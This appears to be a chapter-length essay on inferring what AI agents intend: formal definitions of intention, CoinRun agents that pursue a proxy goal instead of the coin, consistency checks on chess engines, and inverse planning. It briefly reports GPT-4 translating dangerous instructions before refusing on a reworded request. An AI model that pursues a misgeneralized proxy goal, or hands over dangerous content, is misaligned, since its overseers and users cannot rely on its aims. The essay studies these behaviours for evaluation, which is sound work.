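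Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner saw that "intends" is often the wrong word when chance plays a large part. They suggest that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win the jackpot. But that distinction doesn't help with the draw, which was the program's reason for giving the checks.

Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. The diagram must also contain a path of arrows from the decision through the outcome to some utility. Alice's car fails the second condition because no arrow leads from the car to Bob's utility.

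### Doing without the agent's beliefs

Observers can't directly read a neural network's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses a model of the real environment and needs no utilities. In the settings in W, the observer fixes the outcomes in Y at the values they would have had under the agent's original policy. If the agent now follows a different policy, and fixing fewer outcomes or fixing them in fewer settings would not have changed its policy, it behaviorally intended those outcomes.

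The two definitions agree if the agent meets two demanding conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning it maximizes expected utility after every possible change to the environment. It must also follow π instead of the alternative π̂ only when π is strictly better.

The proof uses the fact that guaranteeing outcomes π would have produced anyway doesn't change how much π is worth. If the agent then switches to π̂, π̂ must be worth at least as much as π, because the agent is optimal. This is the inequality in the first definition. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If π̂ is strictly better, the agent must switch. If the two are equal, the agent could choose either, and the second condition makes it switch.

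In chess, several moves are often equally good. Suppose a program playing White sacrifices its knight in order to win. If the rules guaranteed White a win whatever it played, every other move would be just as good as the sacrifice, so the first definition would still count the program as having intended to win. But the program would have no reason to change its move, and if it still sacrificed the knight out of indifference, the behavioral test would miss its intention.

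### Testing the knight sacrifice

In the puzzle with the knight on f4, White sacrifices the knight on g6 to open the h-file and then mates with the rook. Removing Black's h7 pawn to open the file in advance doesn't work as a test with White's rook on a4, because the knight on f4 still blocks the rook's path to h4 and White has no immediate mate. The knight move both opens the file and clears the rook's path, and White needs both to mate.

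To test the open file by itself, put the rook on a3 from the start. The combination still works (knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook mates on h3), but the knight is no longer in the way. The observer can then edit this new position:

| Edit | Effect | Response of a program that plays for mate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Black's h7 pawn | The h-file is already open | Mates at once with the rook on h3 |
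| Add a black pawn on g6 | Black already has two pawns on the g-file | Still plays the knight to g6 |
| Add a black bishop on c8 | The bishop can capture a rook on h3 | Does not sacrifice the knight |

If the program mates with the rook after the first edit, that is evidence that it sacrificed the knight to open the file. If it still puts the knight on g6, it probably had another aim, perhaps the check. In the second edited position, the knight captures the new pawn, the h7 pawn recaptures and the rook mates as before. A program that still plays this way did not sacrifice its knight to double Black's pawns.

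The bishop on c8 prevents the mate, so this edit is closer to Duff's test than to Ward and colleagues'. It helps show why the program wanted the file open. If the program stops sacrificing its knight, it wanted the open file for the mate. If it continues, it may value open files for their own sake or may not have noticed the bishop.

It is harder to test whether the program aims to lose its knight, because removing the knight in advance makes the move impossible. The experimenter could instead add a rule that White's knight leaves the board after Black's reply if it is still there. A program that plays for mate would still choose g6, since any other move would lose the knight for nothing. For that program, losing the knight is a drawback it accepts, as with Bob's garage. A program that was trying to get rid of its knight could now do so with any move.

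These verdicts depend on how the observer divides up the events. Black's capture on g6 both removes the knight and opens the file. An observer who uses a single variable, "the pawn takes the knight", will conclude that the program intended the knight's capture. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing in a version of the trolley problem where someone can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting one man will stop it. Whoever diverts the trolley intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, but intends the death if a single variable covers both.

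### The coin at the end of the level

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioral definition to agents that play CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes CoinRun as a game in which the agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

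Ward and colleagues first consider the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the end. They conclude that the agent did not intend to get the coin, because its policy didn't change when the coin was right in front of it.

Other experiments support this conclusion. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the training and then made the coin invisible, which barely changed the agent's average reward. The agent seems to have collected coins mostly by bumping into them on its way to the end. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a crude program that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50 percent. The researchers think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. In one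 level, the coin was visible behind the agent, which kept jumping up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

A little evidence points the other way. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it, so their agent may have been weakly drawn to the coin.

The result is very different when the coin's position varies in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in new places. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere. These results are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each. According to Ward and colleagues, such an agent intended to get the coin, because it stops heading for the end when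 the coin is in front of it.

### Does a coin in the path guarantee the coin?

This applies the definition loosely. To guarantee the coin, the experimenter would have to make sure that the agent gets it no matter what the agent does. A coin in front of the agent is easy to get, but the agent still has to take it. Langosco and colleagues guaranteed even less, since they put the coin in random accessible places and not specifically in the agent's path.

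The test is also hard to interpret if taking the coin ends the level, because the agent will then stop heading for the right-hand end whether it wanted the coin or not. To apply the test properly, the experimenter would have to credit the agent with the coin at the start, let the level continue and see whether the agent still runs right. Even then, an agent trained on the standard game would never have seen a level continue after it got the coin. It might run right because it had learned to do so whenever no coin was in view.

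These experiments show clearly whether the agent's route depends on the coin's position, which is good evidence about its goal. The agent trained with varied coin positions has the coin as a goal, and the other agent doesn't. The evidence about intention is more indirect.

It is also unclear whether the coin-ignoring agent intended to reach the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end, it kept going right all 114 times it got there. Armstrong and colleagues' agent also kept jumping after it had reached the end and was stuck at the wall. Neither agent changed its behavior once it had secured the outcome. "Move right" therefore describes these agents better than "get to the end", although an agent that did intend to reach the end might also carry on once it had nothing left to gain.

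Langosco and colleagues' agent also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, so researchers can look for the kind of disappointment that Ashton and Franklin suggest as a sign of intention. Over 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But in the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate was typically highest just before the agent reached the wall, and the agent went through anyway. An observer who relied on the critic would have concluded that the agent wanted to be at the wall and predicted its behavior wrongly.

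### When the test misleads

Securing outcomes one at a time can hide one of the agent's reasons. If a CoinRun agent wanted both the coin and the end of the level, it would keep running to the right after getting the coin, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it had never wanted the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their CoinRun test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, and that checking every relevant set of outcomes is infeasible. Ten yes-or-no outcomes form 1,023 non-empty sets, even before considering the settings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the problem is manageable in practice when only a few outcomes affect the agent's utility. In chess, only the final result has value in itself, but there can be very many means to it.

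A reflex can also look like adaptation. A thermostat turns off the heating if another heater warms the room, so by the behavioral definition it intended to warm the room. Similarly, a chess program might play the knight to g6 whenever the position matches a pattern that includes a black pawn on h7. If we remove the pawn, the position no longer matches and the program plays a different move, just as it would if it had been playing to open the file.

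The behavioral definition doesn't require the new move to be good. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that are better modeled as rational agents. An observer can at least check that the program takes advantage of the open file, for example by mating on h3. The observer can also make equally visible edits that don't affect the reasons for the move, as in invariance tests.

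A weak agent has the opposite problem, since it may have a reason for its move and fail to notice when that reason no longer applies. Suppose a program has learned that the knight sacrifice leads to mate but is bad at finding rook mates in unfamiliar positions. If we open the file in advance, it may overlook the mate on h3 and sacrifice the knight anyway. Before concluding that the program was never sacrificing the knight to open the file, an observer should check whether it can find similar mates when there is no knight to sacrifice. Robust optimality rules out this kind of failure, but we shouldn't expect a trained network to be robustly optimal in positions unlike those it trained on.

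Ward and colleagues report a misleading case of their own, from the language model GPT-4. A user asked it to translate dangerous instructions from French, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to do what the instructions described, the model refused. Because it refused when the user already had the knowledge, a naive application of the behavioral definition implies that it had translated the text to provide that knowledge.

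They offer two explanations. The extra sentence also stated the purpose of the instructions, so the model may have recognized the danger only after reading it. If so, the model resembles Louis, who didn't know whom he was running over, and the verdict is wrong. Alternatively, the model may have understood the text from the start, and the new wording may have led it to weigh avoiding harm more heavily than being helpful. They think the verdict may be right in that case. Either way, the added sentence did more than secure an outcome. Edits to a chess position can also have more than one effect. For example, removing the h7 pawn opens the file and gives Black's king a new escape square.

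Other researchers define intention differently. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that there is no agreed formal definition, and notes that a textbook on multi-agent systems called the search for one "the road to hell". It describes one tradition that defines intentions in terms of persistent goals, which an agent keeps over time. Ward and colleagues' model contains only one decision, the choice of a whole policy, so it doesn't represent an agent reconsidering its aim between moves. If intention requires persistence, whether the program gave up its knight in order to mate depends partly on what it does with its rook on the next move.

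## Does it choose alike in equivalent positions and keep to one line of play?

A program that gives up its knight in order to mate should keep the knight when an edit to the position prevents the mate, but should still give it up when the mate works, even if the board looks very different. An observer therefore needs to test the program with both edits that affect its supposed aim and edits that don't.

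The same edit can change the right move in one position and leave it unchanged in another. The black bishop on c8 prevents the mate when White's rook starts on a3, but it makes no difference when the rook starts on a4, because the rook then mates on h4, which the bishop doesn't guard. Placing the rook on a3 or a4, with or without the bishop, gives four positions. A program that plays for mate should sacrifice the knight in all of them except the one with the rook on a3 and the bishop on c8. A program that never sacrifices when Black has the extra bishop will wrongly keep the knight when the rook is on a4, and one that ignores the bishop will wrongly sacrifice the knight when the rook is on a3.

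Other irrelevant edits move every piece at once. If we reflect the knight position from left to right, White's knight stands on c4, Black's king on a8, and the sacrifice is now knight to b6. Since neither side can castle, this is the same position with the files renamed. Write T for the reflection and π(m | s) for the probability that the program plays move m in position s. The program treats the two positions alike if, for every legal move,

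π(T(m) | T(s)) = π(m | s)

A program that plays the knight to g6 in 80 percent of its games from the original position should play it to b6 in 80 percent of its games from the reflected one.

### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

Checks like these are useful when the program plays better than anyone who might judge it. Software engineers call the lack of a reliable way to tell whether a program's output is correct the oracle problem. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way around it, metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs are consistent instead of comparing each output with a known answer.

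Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero with its search switched on. They used four checks:

1. **Forced moves.** When a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who is winning. After the knight lands on g6, for example, Black has to take it, so the engine should evaluate the position the same way before and after the capture.
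2. **Board symmetries.** If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game.
3. **Mirrored positions.** White and Black exchange setups, so that in our example Black would have the knight sacrifice.
4. **Recommended moves.** An evaluation is supposed to predict the result of best play, so it should hardly change when the engine plays the move it considers best.

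Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and each one used 400 rounds of tree search. For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The symmetry check needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 random positions in which both sides had the same four pieces. They applied seven symmetries to each position and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. The table gives the share of positions where the evaluation changed by more than each amount.

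| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

A difference of 0.5 separates a certain draw from a position that the player is as likely to win as to draw. Failures that large are rare, but they still occurred in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03 percent). In one of the worst cases, from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, Leela put the chance at zero, because the move allowed White to mate.

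The rows are not strictly comparable. Each pawnless board had seven chances to fail, and Leela's training probably included few boards like it. Leela's good result on mirrored positions is partly due to its input format. The network receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, so a position and its mirror image give it nearly the same input.

More search makes Leela more consistent, but slowly. An eightfold increase in search, from 400 to 3,200 rounds, cut failures on recommended moves by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. With a single round, which amounts to no search, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 3.2 percent of positions, about a hundred times the rate at 400 rounds. The single-round rate is the relevant one for networks that play without search.

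Random sampling also misses many of the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm that starts with 1,000 random boards and selects those whose evaluation changes most when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It then swaps pieces between the selected boards, makes small random changes and repeats the process for up to 20 generations. When they tried it on Leela with 1,600 rounds of search, the evaluation changed by more than 0.75 for 0.01 percent of randomly sampled boards, but for between 0.08 and 0.2 percent of the boards that the algorithm examined in three runs.

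These results all compare evaluations, but an observer who wants to know what a program is trying to achieve needs to compare moves. An engine can fail the check and still pick the same move if it rates every move 0.3 higher on a reflected board than on the original. It can also pass at every threshold in the table and pick a different move, if it rates two moves at 0.50 and 0.49 on one board and at 0.49 and 0.50 on the other. This second problem is much less likely in positions with only one winning move, such as the Lichess puzzles.

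### Stockfish and the order of moves

Stockfish also failed all four checks. Fluri and colleagues tested one version that evaluates positions with a neural network and another that uses handwritten rules. The handwritten version had to search about fifty times as many positions to play equally well, and it was then the more consistent of the two. With equal search, it was no more consistent and sometimes much less so. The researchers take this as slight evidence that consistency depends more on search than on a well-trained evaluation.

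Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, tested Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations on every relation they tried. One relation uses an edit that should matter. Replacing a piece with a better one, such as a rook with a queen, should not worsen its owner's evaluation, and Stockfish seldom failed this test.

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced those results but doubted that they revealed real faults. Many of the test positions were random boards, endgames or chess problems, and Stockfish had searched only ten half-moves deep. When Martin and colleagues used positions from real games and a depth of twenty, most of the discrepancies disappeared. They also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and for every position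 found a depth beyond which it passed.

Martin and colleagues traced many of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish considers the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, and the order affects which continuations Stockfish skips. They altered the program so that it considered corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. At a depth of ten, this eliminated 95 percent of the discrepancies between random positions and their mirror images, and 64 percent of those in positions from Lichess. At a depth of twenty, it eliminated only 10 percent and 5 percent, respectively, although most of the remaining discrepancies were negligible or arose in positions where one side was clearly winning.

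Martin and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is a feature, not a bug. This is a reasonable judgment of the software, since enforcing one order would slow Stockfish down without improving its play. But two different evaluations of equivalent positions still can't both be right.

Language models did far worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six of them to evaluate 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns' worth of each other for only 10.6 percent of the pairs. The models often declared the rotated positions illegal, so their answers evidently depended on how the position was written. Researchers have run related tests on other games by rotating and reflecting grid worlds and by adding irrelevant stones to Go boards.

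### What an inconsistency proves

Equivalent positions have equal correct evaluations, so an engine that evaluates them differently is wrong about at least one, even if we don't know which one or what the correct evaluation is. The inconsistency is evidence of what the engine "believes" about the position, not of what it is trying to achieve. When Leela recommended the rook move to e8, the natural description is that it was playing to win and overlooked a mate. Similarly, a person who finds the knight sacrifice on one side of the board and misses it on the other may be playing for mate both times.

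Frequent inconsistency counts against attributing an aim to a program if it depends on a feature of the board unrelated to that aim. Suppose a program always plays the knight move to g6 but never the reflected move to b6. Then "it plays the knight to g6 when Black's king is on h8" predicts its moves better than "it plays for mate". But the program may just play badly on reflected boards, which the observer can check by testing it on simpler mates there.

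Consistency alone doesn't show that a program has an aim. An engine that evaluates every position as 0 passes all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks, and a program that picks uniformly at random among its legal moves satisfies the equation for π exactly. Invariance is evidence of an aim only if the program also changes its move when an edit to the position matters.

### Bratman on commitment

An agent can also be consistent from one move to the next. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, an intention is a commitment that settles what the agent will do later. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) describes people as acting within partial plans they have already made. These plans settle some questions, raise new ones about means, and rule out some of the answers. For example, a chess player who has decided to attack along the h-file stops considering what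 to aim for, works out how to get a rook there, and dismisses moves that would block the file.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman connects the stability of intentions to people's limited resources and their need to coordinate. Someone who constantly reconsidered everything would get little done, so it is rational to resist reconsidering, often out of habit. This resistance has limits. For example, a sensible chess player drops an attack along the h-file if the opponent closes the file for good.

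Barack and Burnston (2026), in *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, criticize this account from the perspective of reinforcement learning. They take Bratman to claim that forming an intention ends deliberation, precedes planning, and switches the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. They argue that planning means simulating future decisions and their outcomes in a model of the environment. As evidence, they cite experiments in which a first choice affects which options come up at a second stage. People change their first choice when the second-stage rewards, or the chances of reaching them, change. On this view, planning is a way of deliberating, so intentions can't come before it, and the agent selects means and ends together.

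This describes a chess engine's search well. The engine discovers a mate on the h-file and the moves that lead to it in the same calculation, rather than first deciding to mate there and then looking for a way to do it. The argument is incomplete as an objection to Bratman, however, because people may simulate outcomes before they choose and still treat the matter as settled afterwards.

Grünbaum (2026), in *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, defends a view closer to Bratman's with the example of someone who must do something unpleasant before Friday and could put it off every day. In reinforcement-learning models, the person decides afresh each day and uses memory only for facts and values. Grünbaum thinks that people can also remember the decision itself, which is "sticky" and protects them from temptation. A defender of the models could reply that a person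 who acts on Monday didn't find the task so unpleasant after all, or had calculated that waiting was too risky, or had rehearsed the whole sequence of actions. Grünbaum finds all three replies unsatisfactory. The second seems adequate at least for a program, because if waiting is risky enough, acting on Monday is the best choice that day.

### Following a line without remembering it

The same reasoning explains how a policy network that receives only the current board can follow a long line of play perfectly. Suppose such a network, playing White, works out the knight sacrifice and the rook mate, then plays the first move. It keeps nothing from that calculation, so when it receives the new board after Black's reply, with the h-file open, it has to find the rook move to h4 from scratch.

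A program that starts again every move will still find the rook move to h4 if it plays well enough. When a line is the best available from the start, the rest of it is also the best available from every later position on it. If White had something better later, White could have planned to switch to it, and the original line would not have been the best. A perfect player therefore never has a reason to leave its line, and will do so only when another move is equally good. The rook move shows that the program's moves fit together, but it doesn't show that the program has a lasting intention, because a program that starts again every move would also play it.

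To separate the two, an experimenter has to make the original line worse after the agent has started on it. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) did this with 50 people, who steered a figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. They knew that random drift might push the figure off course at any step. In the last trial, the experimenters waited until a participant's step showed which restaurant they had chosen, then pushed the figure the opposite way so that the other restaurant was closer. Thirty-five of the 50 still went to the restaurant they had first chosen, while none of 50 simulated agents that maximized expected utility did.

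In the nine earlier trials, where the drift really was random, people reached the restaurant they had first headed for 96 percent of the time, and the simulated agents did so 92 percent of the time. An observer who saw only undisturbed or mildly disturbed play could hardly have told the people from the agents.

### A test for chess programs

A similar test is possible in chess. In this position it is White's turn, P is a white pawn, and Black's king is too far away to stop either pawn from becoming a queen.

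```
8   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   P  .  .  K  .  .  .  P
4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
1   .  .  .  k  .  .  .  .
```

    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

1. Let the program choose a pawn. Suppose it pushes the a-pawn, and Black moves the king.
2. Put the a-pawn and Black's king back where they were, and advance the h-pawn to h6. The h-pawn now needs two moves to become a queen and the a-pawn needs three.
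3. Record which pawn the program pushes next.
4. Give the same position to a fresh copy of the program that has not seen the earlier moves, and record its choice.

If, over many games, the fresh copy pushes the a-pawn 10 percent of the time and the original program pushes it 60 percent of the time, the difference is due to what happened earlier in the game. The fresh copy is necessary because both pawns still win. A program that values only the result has no reason to prefer the faster pawn, and it might have a fixed preference for a-pawns that has nothing to do with commitment.

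If a network receives only the current board, the two percentages must be equal, so the test is unnecessary. Such a network may play each move with an intention, but it can't carry a commitment from one move to the next. The test is informative for programs with some memory, such as networks that also receive earlier positions or keep some activations between moves.

The percentages could also differ because the program tends to move the same piece twice. To check, the experimenter can add a black pawn on a7 in step 2, which lets the a-pawn advance one square and then blocks it. A committed program that understands the position should now switch to the h-pawn, while one that only repeats itself will push the a-pawn anyway. Conversely, a program might switch pawns because it infers from the first interruption that someone will keep putting its a-pawn back. The experimenter can reduce this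 problem by interrupting at random and setting back both pawns equally often.

Engines that use Monte Carlo tree search are a borderline case. After each move, many of them keep the part of the search tree that still applies, so they build on earlier deliberation, which Bratman says intentions also let people do. But each new round of search can overturn the earlier preference, and the edit in step 2 produces a position that is not in the old tree, so the engine would have to start its search again.

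## Which goal best explains the moves?

A test with edited positions starts from one supposed goal, such as mating on the h-file, and checks whether the program's moves depend on it. An observer who is considering several possible goals, or who has only a record of past moves, can instead use inverse planning, which infers an agent's goal by comparing how likely its observed actions would be under each one. This gives each goal a probability, so the observer can use weak evidence and allow for occasional mistakes by the agent.

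### From goals to moves and back

The observer takes three steps:

1. List the candidate goals and give each a probability before seeing any moves.
2. For each goal, work out how likely a roughly rational agent with that goal would be to choose each action.
3. After each observed action, apply Bayes' rule: multiply each goal's probability by the probability of the action under that goal, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

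If the observer assumed in step 2 that agents always choose the best action, a single wrong turn would rule out the true goal for good. Most versions therefore use the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q_g(s, b))

Q_g(s, a) is the value of action a in state s to an agent with goal g, and the sum covers every action b available in s. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the modeled agent favors better actions. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. If the values of two available actions differ by 2, the agent picks the better one 73 percent of the time at β = 0.5, 88 percent at β = 1 and 98 percent at β = 2.

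Suppose a maze agent is equally likely to be seeking the cheese or the upper right corner, which are in different places. Let β be 1, and let the value of an action be the negative of the remaining distance to the goal. The agent starts in a corridor that leads toward both. Each step forward or back changes its distance to both by the same amount, so it is equally likely to go forward under either goal. The probability that it is seeking the cheese stays at 0.5, however long the corridor is.

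Then the agent comes to a fork and turns left.

| Goal | Distance by the left path | Distance by the right path | Chance of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 4 | 6 | e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88 |
| Corner | 6 | 4 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.12 |

Since the goals started out equally likely, the probability of "cheese" is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. If the agent makes the same choice at a second fork like this one, the probability rises to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98. Each turn toward the cheese multiplies the odds of "cheese" by e², or about 7.4, and each turn toward the corner divides them by the same amount. After the agent turns left, right and left again, the probability is therefore 0.88, the same as after a single left turn.

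These figures depend on β. With β = 0.1, two left turns raise the probability of "cheese" only to 0.60, because such an erratic agent might easily turn left by accident. With β = 5, a single left turn raises it above 0.9999.

If the cheese is always in the corner, each action has the same value whether the goal is to reach the cheese or the corner. Each move is therefore equally likely under both goals, and the probability of each goal stays at 0.5 even after a million moves. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent was in this situation until they moved the cheese.

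Bayes' rule also divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list, even if none of them is right. An agent that keeps its left hand on the wall would turn left at both forks too, and an observer who considered only the cheese and the corner would be 98 percent sure that it wanted the cheese. If the observer included the wall-following rule as a third hypothesis, with all three equally likely at the start, the cheese would end up at 43 percent and the rule at 56 percent. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is meant to answer the separate question of whether any goal explains the moves well.

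### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared the method with human judgment. Sixteen people watched short animations of a dot moving across a 17-by-9 grid with three possible goals, marked A, B and C. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

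When the wall was solid, the way around it was about the shortest route to both A and B, and people rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap, an agent heading for B could have taken a shortcut through it. People who saw the dot go around anyway rated B much lower, although the dot had made exactly the same moves. The softmax rule has this effect because it compares the chosen action with the alternatives.

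In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the agent had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete paths to a single goal and predicted the agent's route from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule based only on the latest move. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect fit.

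| Model | Goal while watching | Goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No model did best in every experiment. People allowed for changes of goal in the first two experiments and for subgoals in the third. The simple rule came very close in the first experiment, because most paths pointed clearly toward one goal. It failed when the latest step fitted A and B equally well but the dot had earlier skipped the gap. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the simple rule rated them about equal.

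The fixed-goal model fitted the first experiment best with β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β = 2. The fixed-goal model allowed only one goal, so it could explain detours only as mistakes. The same path can therefore fit either an erratic agent with a simple goal or a more sensible agent with a complicated one.

These are good results, but they concern how people attribute goals, and people can be wrong. Participants were also told that they were watching intelligent aliens, so the experiments don't test whether people can tell a goal-directed agent from something else.

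Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability Bias*, found that people depart from inverse planning when there are many ways to reach a goal. In their task, 47 people watched an agent collect some of the parts for an item and judged which item it was making. Full inverse planning had a correlation of 0.77 with their answers, while a version that favored predictable plans reached 0.92. The full method did worst when the agent still had several kinds of part to collect. Nakahashi and Yamada designed the tasks so that the two models would disagree, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary situations. Still, chess offers far more possible plans than these tasks did, so agreement with human spectators is a poor standard for judging inferences about a chess program.

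### Agents that plan badly

Inverse planning can take a great deal of computation, because the observer has to work out good play for every candidate goal. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) offers a shortcut for plan recognition, the problem of inferring an agent's goals and plans from its behavior. It uses a classical planner, a program that finds a short sequence of actions to reach a given goal. For each candidate goal, the observer runs the planner twice, once requiring a plan that fits the observed actions and once requiring a plan that doesn't. The more steps the first plan saves over the second, the better the goal explains the observed actions. At the fork in the maze, the shortest route to the cheese takes 4 steps with the left turn and 6 without it. With β = 1, this difference of 2 again gives a left turn a probability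 of 0.88.

Ramírez and Geffner assume that actions have predictable effects and that the agent and the observer have complete information. In chess, both have complete information, but the effect of a move is harder to predict because it depends on the opponent's reply.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that this kind of plan recognition assumes the agent can still reach its goal, so it can't identify the goal of an agent that has ruined its own chances. A related weakness of the softmax rule is that it treats errors as slips in carrying out a choice, which become rarer as their consequences get worse, but many errors happen because a good plan is hard to find.

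The model agent draws a random limit on how many states it will examine, searches until it reaches that limit, and then follows a partial plan to a promising state it has found. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it searches again. The observer simulates several such agents with different goals. As it sees new actions, it gives less weight to the simulated agents whose plans no longer match them.

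In one example, a maze has three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that leads toward the blue gem, without noticing that it should have collected two other keys first, and can no longer get the gem. The method still identifies the blue gem as the agent's goal, because an agent that hadn't planned far enough ahead could easily make this mistake.

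Eight people judged the agent's goal in ten such mazes, six of which contained a failure or a poor plan. The method's results correlated with their judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method based on the softmax rule. In one maze, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed. The softmax method kept favoring the wrong gem because it treated turning back as an ordinary slip.

The pilot had only eight people, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured accuracy on simulated agents whose goals they knew. In the gem mazes, their method ranked the true goal first in 74 percent of cases after a quarter of the path. The softmax method did so in 44 percent, even though it had been given the paths in advance to help it compute the values. After three-quarters of the path, the softmax method was slightly more accurate, at 80 percent compared with 74. The main advantage of modeling limited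 planning in these mazes was identifying the goal sooner.

In chess, planning depth matters most when a program blunders. In the position with the white knight on f4 and a black bishop on e7, the sacrifice on g6 loses the knight and then the rook. An observer who uses the softmax rule with correct values will consider this sacrifice very unlikely for a program whose goal is to win, and may suspect that its goal is to lose. But if the program's search stopped before the bishop took the rook, the sacrifice is the move it would play to win. An observer can also treat planning depth as unknown and infer it together with the goal.

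### Inferring a goal from a single position

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for inferring an agent's goal from a single snapshot, without seeing any moves, by considering both how the agent might have got there and where it might go next. The method assumes that the snapshot is equally likely to come from any point on the agent's path, so each particular point is less likely on a longer path. Suppose that an agent going for the cheese would pass through a certain square on a path of 5 squares, and one going for the corner would pass through it on a path of 10. The chance that a snapshot shows the agent on that square is 1/5 if it is going for the cheese and 1/10 if it is going for the corner. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent is going for the cheese is now two-thirds.

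Earlier researchers simulated complete paths at random and discarded those that missed the observed square. This took over 300,000 paths per goal, even on a 7-by-7 grid. Chandra and colleagues instead start from the observed square and extend paths backward and forward, much as graphics software traces light back from the camera. They got comparable results with ten samples per goal. The method's conclusions correlated strongly with the judgments of 200 people. For example, both the method and the people inferred that an agent standing next to a green key wanted the gem behind the green door.

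A chess position also contains traces of earlier decisions. If White has a rook on h3 and a pawn still on h2, the rook must have made at least two moves to get there. That is some evidence that White wants to attack along the h-file, even for an observer who hasn't seen the game.

### What changes in chess

In the maze, the observer doesn't know which of two final goals the agent has. In chess, the final goal is usually clear, and people argue about subgoals, such as trading queens or opening a file. The rules of chess also describe exactly how moves change the position. Where no such description exists, the observer has to build one. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, used a language model to write one from a verbal account of an obstacle course.

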